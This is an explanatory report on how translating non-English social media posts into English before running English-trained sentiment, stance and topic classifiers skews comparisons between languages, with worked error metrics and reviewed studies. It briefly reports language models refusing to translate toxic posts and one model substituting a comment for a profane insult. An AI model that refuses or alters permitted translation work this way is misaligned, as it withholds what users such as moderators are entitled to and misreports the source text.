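# Bias across languages when machine-translated text is analysed with English-trained tools

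## The translate-then-classify pipeline and its terms

Researchers, companies and governments often want to compare what people write on social media in different languages. With thousands or millions of posts to sort, they need a classifier, a program that learns from examples to assign labels such as "positive" or "negative". Most available classifiers were trained on English text, so a common approach is to machine-translate every post into English and then run one English-trained classifier on the translations. This is the translate-then-classify pipeline, which machine-learning papers call "translate-test".

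The translate-then-classify pipeline goes back at least to 2008. *Cross-lingual Opinions and Emotions Mining in Comparable Documents* (2025) describes how Bautin and colleagues translated texts in eight languages into English that year to compare the feelings in them. Translation can remove or alter what the classifier needs, and the classifier can mislabel translated English even when the translation is sound. If these errors affect some languages more than others, the method will create apparent differences between language communities.

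### One post, step by step

An invented post from Malaysia reads *tambang bas naik lagi, x suka langsung*, which means "bus fares have gone up again, don't like it at all". The "x" is shorthand for *tak*, "not". Malay is the source language, meaning the language the post was written in. Some machine-learning papers instead use "source language" for the language of the training data, which would be English in this case. The transport ministry might want to know whether Malay speakers are unhappier about public transport than English speakers in the same country.

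The ministry starts by searching for posts that contain certain keywords. The search finds this post if the list includes *tambang bas*, but not if someone made the list by translating "public transport" into formal Malay. In *Comparative analysis of public and expert perceptions of electrified vehicles*, Mourtzouchou, Marin and colleagues (2025) gathered tweets on electric cars from every EU country by translating their search terms into each country's official language and searching in English as well. They found fewer tweets from Poland than its population would suggest, and attributed this to how popular the subject is there. They may be right, but a Polish keyword list that missed the words Poles actually use would produce the same shortfall.

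Next, a language identifier predicts the post's language. These programs are often inaccurate on short texts with non-standard spelling, as *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) notes. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) reports the same problem with slang and posts that mix two languages. Malay is hard to identify because it shares much of its vocabulary with Indonesian. If a Malay complaint about bus fares is labelled Indonesian, it can be translated as a post about mining, because *tambang*, the Malay word for "fare", usually means "mine" in Indonesian.

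Teams usually clean the posts before translating them, partly because translation services charge by the character. For *Unveiling Topics and Emotions in Arabic Tweets Surrounding the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the researchers translated only part of their 5.1 million tweets because translating all of them, about 971 million characters, would have cost an estimated US$19,420. Cleaning typically removes links, user names and digits. A rule that also removed single letters standing alone would delete the "x" from the Malay post and reverse its meaning.

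At the translation step, a translator that does not recognise the shorthand may return something like "bus fares up again, x like it at all". *Exploring Social Media Posts on Lifestyle Behaviors* describes this problem with the Malay "x": slang and dialect can come through untranslated, and the classifier then labels the garbled post "neutral". The researchers corrected unclear posts by hand and reran the analysis, which nobody could do for millions of posts. The general term is information loss, meaning that something needed for the right label is missing from the translation or altered in it.

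Some posts never reach the classifier because they aren't translated. Chew, Weisman and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis*, dropped Serbian halfway through their study because their tweets were in Cyrillic script and they found that Google Translate supported Serbian only in Latin script. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxic posts in 17 languages, found that large language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, which is what a moderator most needs to see.

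The English-trained classifier then assigns a label. It may mislabel even a flawless translation, because translated English differs in wording and style from the English in its training examples. Researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift. The label adds one to the count of neutral posts in the Malay row of a table, where readers cannot see the "x".

An English post about the same fares skips translation, so the classifier works on the words the author typed, in the language of its training examples. The two rows of the ministry's table are therefore produced differently, and translation errors affect only the Malay row. Tests of translation do not necessarily detect this difference. Chew and colleagues tested 16 languages by translating tweets into English and back, but they left out English tweets because the procedure makes no sense for them. Their test does not show how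 a translated post compares with one originally written in English.

### Sentiment, stance and topic

Sentiment is whether a text expresses a positive, negative or neutral feeling. For example, "don't like it at all" is negative. Stance is whether the author is for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a policy or a person. A text can be positive in sentiment but against its target, as in "So happy the court stopped the fare rise!", where the target is the fare rise. Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, measured both sentiment and stance in 87,617 messages. The pro-Palestine channels wrote in a markedly more negative tone than the pro-Israel ones, which were mostly neutral and report-like, but each group firmly supported its own side.

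A topic model works out what texts are about without being given a list of topics. It groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each topic a document contains. It might group "bus", "fare", "ticket" and "late" into one topic and assign most of the Malay post to it. Mourtzouchou and colleagues used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, which returns a table of the mix of topics in each tweet and a table of the mix of words in each topic. One of their twelve topics consisted of badly translated tweets, often with abbreviations or slang, and they dropped it.

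### Why translate into English

Researchers translate text into English mostly because a classifier needs many hand-labelled examples, and English has far more of these than other languages do. In datasets on hate speech, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found English well ahead of Italian and German, the next most studied. *AtlasNLP* (2026) catalogues language datasets covering more than 1,200 languages. English appears in about half of its core records that name a country and in 70.7% of those that name none. Even datasets for testing multilingual systems are often translated from English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) counted 242 such datasets, of which 85 were translations from English. The researchers who studied the Arabic tweets translated them because they could find no reliable tool for detecting emotions in Arabic.

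Using one classifier for all languages also makes the pipeline look fair, but it removes only some of the inequality between them. In *Feminist voices, partisan networks*, Larrondo-Ureta, Peña-Fernández and colleagues (2026) studied 122,972 tweets by 620 members of the European Parliament and put every non-English tweet through Google Translate. They argue that this placed all the tweets in "a common linguistic space" and reduced the risk of favouring languages with more mature software. The argument has some merit, since with a good Spanish tool and a poor Maltese one, the Spanish results would be more trustworthy. But translators also handle some languages better than others, so some of the inequality moves from the classifier to the translator, and the English tweets are not translated at all.

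Larrondo-Ureta and colleagues are open about much of this. They warn that translation may distort irony, hashtags and terms to do with feminism and LGBTQ+ rights. They also had to search the translations for such terms, in English, to count the tweets about equality. Women posted more of these than men did, and the strength of that link varied a good deal by country, from 0.27 in Austria down to 0.03 in the Czech Republic on a scale from 0 to 1. The authors point to party systems and the make-up of national delegations, and caution against ranking the countries. Poor translation of the search terms could also weaken the link in the languages where it went worst. (Their sentiment model is a partial exception to the pipeline: it learned from political tweets from Greece, Spain and the United Kingdom, so its training was not in English alone.)

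The pipeline has two main alternatives. One is to apply a multilingual model, a language model trained on many languages, to the original post. The other, "translate-train", is to translate the labelled English examples into the source language and train a classifier on those.

### Counting the errors

Suppose Malay speakers label 1,000 of the ministry's Malay posts by hand, and the pipeline labels the same posts.

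| | Pipeline: negative | Pipeline: not negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actually negative | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Actually not negative | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the pipeline labels correctly, which here is (120 + 760) / 1,000, or 88%. A program that never used the label "negative" would still score 80%, because 800 of the 1,000 posts are not negative. The false negative rate is the share of negative posts that the pipeline fails to label as negative, 80 / 200 = 40%. The false positive rate is the share of the other posts that it wrongly labels negative, 40 / 800 = 5%. These two rates matter more than accuracy for a comparison between languages, because they show the direction of the error. Here the pipeline reports 160 negative posts when there are 200, so Malay speakers look more content than they are.

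F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "negative" labels that are right, 120 / 160 = 0.75. Recall is the share of negative posts that the pipeline finds, 120 / 200 = 0.60, which is one minus the false negative rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

It is low whenever either of the two is low. Papers often compute an F1 for each label and average them.

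Accuracy and F1 can differ widely. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Classification Approaches Enabling Topic Discovery for Multilingual Social Media Data*, Uniyal, Bashar and Nayak (2026) trained a multilingual model, mBERT, on English tweets and used it to classify Japanese tweets as relevant or irrelevant to hydrogen energy. Its accuracy was 50.2% and its F1 was 33.8%. If half the test tweets are relevant, a program that labels every tweet irrelevant would score almost the same. It would get 50% accuracy and an F1 of 67% for "irrelevant" and zero for "relevant", which averages 33%. Across the whole collection, mBERT labelled 99.6% of the Japanese tweets irrelevant.

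### The pipeline in use

In the University of Warsaw master's thesis *Sentiment of tweets and socio-economic characteristics as the determinants of voting behavior*, Krochmal (2020) asked whether the mood of a district's tweets helps explain how it voted in the 2019 Polish parliamentary election. Krochmal began with 236,374 Polish tweets from the month before and the month after the vote, then removed links, user names, hashtags, digits and most emoji from the text. Krochmal also discarded very short tweets and every tweet with a misspelt word, which left 122,719 tweets.

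The spelling rule had a reason. In one tweet the author describes telling a nightmare on Snapchat and bursting into tears, with a typo in the word for crying. Google Translate returned "I told this nightmare on snap and got over it", which makes a sad tweet mildly positive. (The same rule would probably have thrown out the Malay post with its "x".)

VADER, an English tool that works from a word list, sorted 32.1% of the translated tweets correctly into positive, negative and neutral, slightly worse than guessing, and 40% after Krochmal reduced the words to their dictionary forms. Krochmal then dropped the neutral category and settled on a ready-made English model. With two labels, where guessing would score about 50%, the model correctly classified 66.7% of hand-labelled Polish tweets in translation and 71.1% of a separate set of tweets originally in English. Different tweets and different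 annotators may account for some of that gap, so it is at best a rough indication of how much translation reduces accuracy.

The model's labels gave an average mood for each of the 126 districts with more than 100 tweets. Districts with happier tweets voted slightly less for Law and Justice, the governing party, after controlling for factors such as urbanisation and age. Because every tweet was in Polish, translation errors presumably affected all the districts in much the same way, adding more noise than bias to the result. In a comparison between languages, the errors can differ from one language to another and bias the result.

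Uniyal and colleagues applied a translate-then-classify pipeline to about 9.3 million tweets on hydrogen energy in four languages. They labelled 5,000 of the English tweets by hand as relevant or irrelevant and trained an English classifier on them. They then used it to sort the rest, with the Japanese, Korean and Hindi tweets translated into English. They tested the classifier on 750 tweets per language.

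| Language | Tweets sorted | Accuracy in the test | Share labelled relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4,769,850 | 97.7% | 50.6% |
| Hindi | 27,258 | 90.6% | 35.8% |
| Korean | 148,040 | 86.0% | 17.9% |
| Japanese | 2,459,340 | 79.9% | 16.2% |

The same classifier gets about 2% of English tweets wrong and 20% of Japanese ones. Working out how far this distorts the last column would require the false positive and false negative rates for each language, but the paper gives only accuracy and F1. The test may also overstate the pipeline's accuracy. The people who labelled the non-English test tweets consulted translations, so where a mistranslation misled both them and the classifier, the error would count as a correct answer. The Japanese total is also incomplete, since the runs that left the tweets in Japanese covered 4,364,391 of them, and about 1.9 million of these are missing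 from the translated run.

Uniyal and colleagues then model the topics in the tweets the classifier kept. They interpret the results as regional differences, with Japan leading in technology and English-speaking regions prioritising large-scale deployment. They offer these findings as a guide to market entry and investment.

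## How translation changes the sentiment of a post

Translating a post into English can change its sentiment in several ways. One is to lose a "not", as in the invented Malay post about bus fares. Some of these changes are mistranslations that better software can fix, but others occur even with a good human translator.

### How the feeling gets lost

Translation sometimes removes the word that carries a post's sentiment. In *How Translation Alters Sentiment*, Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2015) studied posts in Levantine Arabic, the dialects of Syria and its neighbours. One post used a misspelt dialect word for "sleeeeeping" to call a match boring. The translation program did not recognise the word and replaced it with a placeholder, producing "match UNK frankly", which English speakers labelled neutral.

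Machine translation can also choose the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. The Chinese character 疼 usually means "hurt", but it can also describe the love of a doting parent or partner. In *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts*, Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2023) found a post in which a woman promises to love the writer for the rest of her life. Google Translate rendered this as "she will hurt me". In one of the Levantine posts, the writer laments that relatives can sting like scorpions. The Arabic word for scorpions can also mean the hands of a clock, and the post was translated as "the minimum taught me that more relatives clock".

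Translation distorts sentiment most when a word has two opposite senses. The Arabic word *rahiba* means "terrible" in standard Arabic but often "great" in dialect. Saadany and Orăsan (2020), in *Is it Great or Terrible?*, ran Arabic book reviews through Google Translate. The reviews mixed standard Arabic with dialect, mostly Egyptian. Google Translate turned one reader's praise for a great novel into a description of a terrible novel whose "only flaw is the last part". Among the most frequent words of this kind, it turned the positive sense negative around 65% of the time, producing phrases such as "terrible masterpiece". It did much better with the negative sense. Anyone who analysed those translations would think Egyptian readers were more critical than they are.

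Machine translation often renders idioms word for word. In Arabic, a funny book is said to have "light blood", and Google Translate rendered one such description as "The book of his blood is light". The English makes no sense, and a classifier would probably label it neutral.

Grammatical errors in translation, especially with negation, can also change a post's sentiment. Egyptian Arabic can negate a verb by placing a marker around it. Google Translate often missed this marker, so "I didn't like it" became "I love it". In Chinese, the character 好 usually means "good", but it can also mean "very". In a post about being in a very bad mood, Google Translate translated it as "good" and dropped the "not" that followed, producing "I'm in a good mood". Chinese writers also leave out the subject of a sentence when it is obvious. An angry "Will you die if you pull me up?" became "Can I die if I pull",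 which sounds more frightened than angry.

Irony can be lost even when the translator gets the words right. One Levantine post complains about a water leak and adds that the good is still coming, a common Arabic way of saying that worse will follow. English speakers read the translation literally and labelled it neutral.

Even a faithful translation can read differently in another culture. One Arabic post is a prayer, translated as "God have mercy on our dead God cure our patients". Every Arabic speaker who labelled it chose "positive". English speakers noticed the mentions of the dead and the sick, and 70% of them chose "negative". It is hard to say how the translation could be better.

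### The Arabic experiment

When a label changes, the translator may have made a mistake or the labeller may have misread a good translation. Mohammad and colleagues separated these causes by crossing human and machine translation with human and machine labelling. They used 1,199 Levantine posts that already had human translations into English, and 2,000 tweets from Syria that did not. Their translation program, Portage, built its output from short phrases found in existing bilingual texts.

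At least ten people labelled each text as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. Arabic speakers labelled the originals and English speakers the translations. The researchers also ran an Arabic classifier on the originals and an English one on the translations. The table shows how often each of the other methods matched the Arabic speakers' label for the original post.

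| What was labelled | By whom | Levantine posts | Syrian tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human translation | English speakers | 71.31% | no human translation |
| Human translation | English classifier | 67.73% | no human translation |
| Machine translation | English speakers | 57.21% | 71.05% |
| Machine translation | English classifier | 62.08% | 79.16% |
| Original Arabic | Arabic classifier | 65.31% | 79.35% |
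| Nothing (always answer "negative") | | 47.95% | 67.50% |

People disagree about sentiment even without translation. On average, 73.82% of the Arabic speakers who labelled a Levantine post chose its most common label. Mohammad and colleagues compare this figure with the 71.31% for human translation and conclude that translation affects sentiment, but not dramatically. They may slightly understate the effect, because the 73.82% measures how often individuals agreed with their own group's majority, whereas the 71.31% measures how often two groups' majorities agreed. Majority labels vary less than individual ones, so the majorities of two groups of Arabic speakers would probably have agreed more than 73.82% of the time.

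Machine translation had a much larger effect, lowering the match among human labellers by another 14 points. Labellers often marked a translated post neutral when the original had been positive or negative. Arabic speakers called 10.6% of the original Levantine posts neutral, while English speakers gave that label to 21.8% of the human translations and 27.3% of the machine translations. Among the Syrian tweets, the neutral share rose from 10.1% to 19.6%, mostly because the positive share fell from 22.4% to 14.3%. The negative share barely changed, from 67.5% to 66.2%. If a researcher compared such translations with posts first written in English, the Arabic speakers would look less emotional than they are, and the Syrians in particular would look less happy.

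The English classifier labelled machine-translated text more accurately than English speakers did, by 5 points on the Levantine posts and 8 on the Syrian tweets. The researchers had trained it on machine-translated posts from the same collection, paired with the labels Arabic speakers gave the originals. They trained on nine tenths of the posts, tested on the remaining tenth, and rotated until they had tested every post. The classifier could therefore learn the translation system's recurring errors. The system, Portage, consistently turned an Arabic phrase meaning "Oh God grant victory to" into "God forsake", so English speakers labelled those tweets negative. The classifier labelled them all correctly because its training data paired "God forsake" with positive labels.

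The system had also learned that neutral posts were rare. It labelled only 1.1% of the machine-translated Levantine posts neutral, while the English speakers labelled 27.3% neutral. Only about a tenth of the originals were neutral, so this probably accounts for part of the system's lead.

The English classifier is therefore quite unlike an off-the-shelf tool. A classifier trained on ordinary English would have no basis for labelling "God forsake" as positive. To replicate the experiment's set-up, a team would need posts labelled by speakers of the source language, but teams that rely on translation usually don't have these. The 62.08% and 79.16% figures are better read as the pipeline's performance in 2015 after someone had adapted it to one language and one translator.

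With that help, the translated route nearly tied with the Arabic classifier on the Syrian tweets. They differed by 0.19 points, or about four tweets in 2,000, and both scored about 12 points higher than a program that labelled every tweet negative. On the Levantine posts, which were more evenly split between positive and negative, translation lowered accuracy by 3 points.

The English classifier also used lists of positive and negative English words. When the researchers removed these lists, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on the human translations but only 1.3 on the machine translations. This would be expected if machine translation had already removed many of the sentiment words. Such a loss would also make word-list tools such as VADER less reliable.

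### Why the labels changed

To find out what had gone wrong, Mohammad and colleagues gave 300 cases to a judge fluent in both languages, who spent 12 hours coding the reasons. A case could have more than one reason.

| Reason for the change (cases out of 100) | Levantine, human translation | Levantine, machine translation | Syrian, machine translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad translation of any kind | 41 | 95 | 91 |
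| Feeling words disappeared | 11 | 58 | 80 |
| Feeling words added | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite feeling words | 9 | 37 | 8 |
| Grammar, word order and the like | 26 | 13 | 12 |
| Cultural differences | 73 | 10 | 26 |
| Don't know | 2 | 3 | 4 |

These percentages apply only to a selected sample of Arabic posts. The researchers began with posts whose translation had received a different label from the original, and kept those that the English classifier had labelled correctly, because they wanted to know why it sometimes did better than people. From these they took the 100 in each set on which the Arabic speakers agreed most. The sample therefore excludes every post that the classifier also mislabelled, and those are the posts that would distort a real analysis. The percentages also depend on one person's judgement of what counts as a cultural difference.

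Within the sample, though, the judge nearly always blamed the translation when a machine had produced it. For human translations, the judge blamed culture in 73 cases and the translation in 41. If that pattern holds more widely, better translators will remove many of the errors, but some will remain that have little to do with translation quality.

Choosing how to translate an expression can be hard, even for a person. In one Levantine post, the writer dismisses some people with the words "let them be loved by a gecko". Arabic speakers use this phrase when they are angry or disgusted, and they labelled the post negative. The human translator left out the gecko and wrote "So what, what can I do to them", which English speakers labelled neutral.

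A literal translation would not have preserved the post's negative sentiment. It would have puzzled English readers, and a word-list tool would have counted "loved" as positive. To keep the feeling, the translator would have had to drop the gecko and use an English dismissal of similar force, perhaps "to hell with them". The same Arabic phrase can therefore come out neutral, positive or negative in English, and the literal version is the furthest from the original sentiment. The English classifier did label the translator's version negative, which was a condition for inclusion in the sample. But it labelled 56% of all the human-translated posts negative, so it may have been right largely by chance.

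### Newer translators

Portage is an older type of translation software that neural networks have since replaced, so its error rates don't describe current systems. For a word it did not know, a current system would more likely produce a fluent guess than a placeholder, and the guess is harder to spot.

Qian and colleagues tested the neural version of Google Translate in May 2022 on about 5,500 posts from the Chinese microblog platform Weibo. Two qualified translators compared each post with its English version and marked every error that affected the emotion. About half of the posts had at least one. In 41.58%, the error was "major" or "critical", meaning that the translation conveyed a noticeably different emotion. Joyful posts fared best. Many of the errors involved swear words and slang, including insults that users disguise with characters that sound the same.

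Half is a high figure, but it needs careful interpretation because the researchers had removed neutral posts, so every post in the test expressed an emotion that translation could lose. They also counted shifts between emotions, such as fear to anger, that would leave a simple "negative" label unchanged. The two translators agreed reasonably well on whether a post contained an error (a kappa score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on how severe the error was (0.37).

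Language models have since taken over much translation work. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) tested three that are small enough to run on a single graphics card: EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2. They translated 7,386 English Reddit comments into German, French, Spanish, Italian and Polish and then back into English, a method called back-translation, and measured how well English classifiers could still detect 22 emotions.

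The average loss was modest, between 2.9 and 4.9 points of F1 depending on the set-up, but losses varied widely by emotion. In the best set-up, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.90 for gratitude and from 0.57 to 0.47 for anger. A pipeline with losses like these would still find most thank-you messages but would miss more of the angry ones, which matters because ministries and companies are often looking for complaints.

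Telling the models to preserve "the emotions, tone, and intensity" made almost no difference to the scores, and made them slightly worse for Aya and Gemma, but it did change individual translations. With the plain instruction, Gemma replaced one profane insult with a remark that the phrase was offensive and best left untranslated, so the classifier would receive a calm sentence instead of an insult. EuroLLM, also with the plain instruction, turned "Sad RIP" into "Garden RIP", because *sad* is Polish for "orchard".

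This test is probably easy for the translation systems, because the comments were originally written in English and the five other languages are all European ones with plenty of training text. It provides little evidence of how translation changes sentiment in Levantine dialect or Weibo slang.

In *CULTURE-CMT*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 40,000 Chinese social media comments and selected 572 that are difficult to translate because of slang, because their meaning depends on the surrounding conversation, or both. One commenter complains that "Ziwei" has no fighting spirit. Ziwei is a well-known character in a television drama, but under a post about the Rome Masters the name is a nickname for the tennis player Alexander Zverev.

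The researchers tested 33 configurations of recent models on these comments. An automatic judge decided whether each English version kept the meaning, feeling and intent of the original. In its reasoning mode, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra failed on 29.2% of the comments when given only the comment, and on 20.5% when also given the post and any parent comment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 20.8% either way. The lowest failure rate was 17.7%, from a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on 1.2 million translated comments. That model had the conversation as context, and failed on 22.9% without it. Every model for which the researchers show a breakdown did worst on slang that also depended on context.

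Teams that translate posts before classifying them usually translate each post on its own, so the relevant failure rates are those for translation without the surrounding conversation. Supplying the conversation would be an easy improvement where the data include it.

Wu and colleagues chose the comments for their difficulty, so, as they point out, the rates do not measure how often these models fail on ordinary comments. A failed translation also does not necessarily change the sentiment. The judge is a language model that agreed with human experts on 77.3% of a test set about whether a translation was acceptable, so differences of a point or two between models mean little. The test does show that strong models still mistranslate slang fairly often. Neither this test nor the one by Wiśniewski and Czudy reports separate results for irony, so it is unclear how much better the newer models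 are at translating it.

### Why quality scores miss the problem

Choosing a translator with good quality scores may not avoid these problems. The usual scores compare the machine's output with a human "reference" translation. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that the two share. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers, then measures how similar the lists from the two translations are.

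Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* that all three metrics can give high marks to a translation that reverses the sentiment. In an Arabic tweet about a terrorist attack, the writer says that God would not forgive the attacker if he had blown himself up "in your country". Twitter's built-in translator dropped the "not". METEOR scored this translation 0.92 out of 1, and a version that kept the "not" only 0.93, because it treats "not" as a minor function word.

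BERTScore has a different weakness. Words with opposite meanings appear in similar sentences, so a language model represents them with similar numbers. When the same translator changed "What is this amount of happiness" to "What is this amount of anger", the translation still scored 0.85 on BERTScore.

The remedy that Saadany and colleagues propose is to lower a score according to how far the sentiment has moved. Their measure sets aside the words that the translation and the reference share, and looks up the rest in a dictionary that rates words from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). For each text it averages these ratings, giving stronger words more weight. If the averages are S_t for the translation and S_r for the reference, then

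penalty = |S_r − S_t| / 2

adjusted score = original score × (1 − penalty)

In the example, "anger" is rated −0.669 and "happiness" 0.856. The penalty is (0.856 + 0.669) / 2 ≈ 0.76, which lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.20.

The researchers tested the adjustment on 400 translated tweets, 300 of which had mistranslated sentiment as their only error. Before the adjustment, human ratings of how well the sentiment was preserved correlated only weakly with BLEU (0.16) and somewhat better with BERTScore (0.39). Afterwards, the correlations rose to 0.33 and 0.59. The tweets were chosen to be difficult, so the metrics would probably perform better on an ordinary sample.

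The adjustment has little effect when a translation turns "I was saddened by him" into "I made him sad", because the feeling word is much the same and only the roles are reversed. It also needs a human reference translation for every post, so a team can use it to help choose a translator but not to check millions of new posts.

The same problem occurs with COMET, a newer score that uses a neural network. Wiśniewski and Czudy also rated their back-translations with COMET, and EuroLLM averaged 0.87, which they describe as high fidelity. In the same set-up, the classifier's F1 on anger fell by about ten points.

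Some changes show up only across a whole collection of texts. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, compared Russian texts with English versions by human translators and by Google Translate. The texts were three classic novels and transcripts of the Russian president's press conferences at G8 and G20 summits. They counted how many different positive, negative and "epistemic" words appeared in each version. Epistemic words, such as "perhaps" and "clearly", express certainty or opinion.

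The human translators tended to vary their words to suit the context, while Google Translate tended to repeat the most common English equivalent. This loss of variety was clearest for epistemic words, the only group with a statistically significant difference reported between the human and machine translations of the novels. Standard similarity measures, applied to one of the novels, missed it and rated the two translations as nearly alike. If "I suspect", "I reckon" and "I'm convinced" all become "I think", each sentence is roughly right, but a classifier can no longer distinguish cautious writers from certain ones.

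Comstock and colleagues also found that the Russian transcripts used fewer emotional words than Russian normally does, while both English versions used about as many as English normally does. Translation made these restrained speakers sound ordinary, whereas the emotional writers of the Arabic posts came out sounding neutral. The evidence is thin, since the transcripts contain only about 12,000 Russian words and neither they nor the novels resemble social media posts. But favouring the most usual English wording is a well-known trait of translationese, the wording and style that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language.

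## Why classifiers trained on English misread translated text

An English-trained classifier can mislabel text even when the translation is accurate. Unanue, Haffari and Piccardi (2023), in *T3L*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). One Spanish sentence reports that a detainee denied that Al Qaeda had *agentes* in Southern California. The other, which follows from it, says that Al Qaeda may not have had *agentes* in California. The machine translator used "operatives" in one sentence and "agents" in the other. Both are good translations, but the classifier labelled the pair "neutral", probably because it did not connect the two words.

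The translation lost no meaning that the classifier needed, so the error came from distribution shift.

Classifiers learn whatever patterns predict the labels in their training data, including superficial ones. In natural language inference, they tend to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed how translation affects this shortcut, using XNLI, a set of English sentence pairs that professional translators had translated into 14 other languages. They translated the two sentences of each pair separately, which leaves fewer shared words. When the pairs were machine-translated back into English, the English language model RoBERTa labelled 40.7% of them neutral, compared with 32.8% of the original English pairs. The true share was a third.

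Sentiment classifiers may also rely on shortcuts. A faithful translation of the Malay post about bus fares is "Bus fares have gone up again. I do not like it at all." An English-speaking commuter might have typed "fares up AGAIN, hate this". Both are negative, but English tweets include many posts like the commuter's and few like the translation, so a classifier trained on them may be less likely to label the translation negative.

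### Can current translations still be told apart from original English?

Distribution shift still matters partly because machine translations don't read like original writing. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, describes translationese as largely independent of translation quality. Even professional translators tend to translate too literally, and to explain more and use a narrower vocabulary than people writing in their own language. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives the example of "A silly thing happened", which can come out word for word as *en fånig sak hände*. That isn't wrong, but *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened") is more idiomatic Swedish.

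In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of translated text on speeches from the European Parliament. Half were originally in English, and human translators had translated the other half into English from ten other languages. The detector used only stylistic features, such as how often each common function word occurs and which parts of speech follow one another. It classified 99.36% of new speeches correctly.

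The researchers then tested the classifier on machine translations, which it had never seen in training. It flagged as translated 90% of the English text from Google Translate, 92.8% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 93.1% from Llama 3.3. The clues can be too small for a reader to consider them translation errors. In the German version of the experiment, for example, frequent use of *auch* ("also") was one of the strongest signs of original writing.

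These rates may be somewhat high. When Valentini and colleagues repeated part of the work on a collection limited to confirmed native speakers, the English detector's accuracy fell to 94.16%, and the German detector flagged 76.0% of Gemini's German translations, down from 100%. They did not repeat the test on machine-translated English. Both language models are older than today's best.

A bigger difficulty is that social media posts are short. Translationese shows up more clearly in long texts, and the speeches came in chunks of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) studied the related problem of telling machine translations from human ones. On single English sentences from medical and conversational texts, their trained detectors scored 51% to 58%, where guessing would score 50%. On chunks of up to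 300 tokens, they scored 74% to 86%. The detectors also caught fewer translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than by the systems whose output they had been trained on.

A single translated post therefore probably carries few recognisable marks of translation, but one unfamiliar word, such as "operatives", can be enough for the classifier to misread it. A comparison between languages rests on thousands of posts. If translated wording makes the classifier slightly more likely to label a post "neutral", the resulting errors all skew the comparison in the same direction, and the ministry cannot cancel them out by collecting more posts.

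The strength of translationese may also vary by language. Kunilovskaya tested whether translators produce more of it when the task is harder. Complex sentence structure in the original and many plausible translations for its words were among the best predictors. These factors explained only part of the variation, and the study covered only English and German, so it is a guess that languages less like English produce more translationese.

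### Separating lost information from distribution shift

When a pipeline mislabels a translated post, the cause could be information loss, distribution shift or both. Retraining the classifier can help with unfamiliar wording, but it cannot restore a "not" that the translator dropped.

Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, estimate the two effects with back-translation. They start with labelled English training data and test data and back-translate both through another language. Let T stand for training data and E for test data, with "src" for the original English and "bt" for the back-translated English. If acc(T, E) is the accuracy of a classifier trained on T and tested on E, then

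information loss = [acc(T_src, E_src) − acc(T_bt, E_bt)] / 2

distribution shift = [acc(T_bt, E_bt) − acc(T_src, E_bt)] / 2

Suppose the ministry does this with English posts, using Malay as the other language, and gets these invented results.

| Training posts | Test posts | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 90% |
| Back-translated | Back-translated | 86% |
| Original | Back-translated | 84% |

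The bottom row is closest to the usual pipeline, where a classifier trained on original English labels translations. Training on back-translated posts instead raises accuracy from 84% to 86%. The test posts are the same in both cases, so unfamiliar wording caused the 2-point loss. The gap from 86% to 90% remains even though the classifier has learned from text like the test posts. Artetxe and colleagues attribute a gap of this kind to lost information.

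Back-translation translates the text twice and the pipeline translates it only once, so the formulas halve both gaps. Information loss is (90 − 86) / 2 = 2 points and distribution shift is (86 − 84) / 2 = 1 point. The ministry would therefore expect about 87% accuracy on Malay posts.

The information-loss figure probably also includes the effect of translation errors in the training data. If back-translation drops a "not" from a training post, the post keeps its old label and the classifier learns from a wrong example. A classifier trained on original English doesn't have this problem, so the formula may overstate the loss in a pipeline that uses one.

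### Is it right to divide by two?

Halving assumes that translating out of English does as much damage as translating into it. If translating into English caused a quarter of the damage in the ministry's test, the true figures would be 1 point and 0.5 points, and if it caused three quarters, they would be 3 points and 1.5 points.

Halving could be wrong in either direction. Translation systems may work better into English than out of it, in which case halving overstates the pipeline's losses. *MASIVE* (2024), a study of how well models identify feelings in English and Spanish, offers this as a possible explanation for why training on machine-translated text lowered scores by 36% on average in Spanish but by 27% in English.

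However, the Malay text in the ministry's test would itself be a translation from English, so it would probably be standard Malay without shorthand such as "x". Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that translated text may be easier to translate than original text. The formula could therefore greatly underestimate the information lost in translating slang-filled posts.

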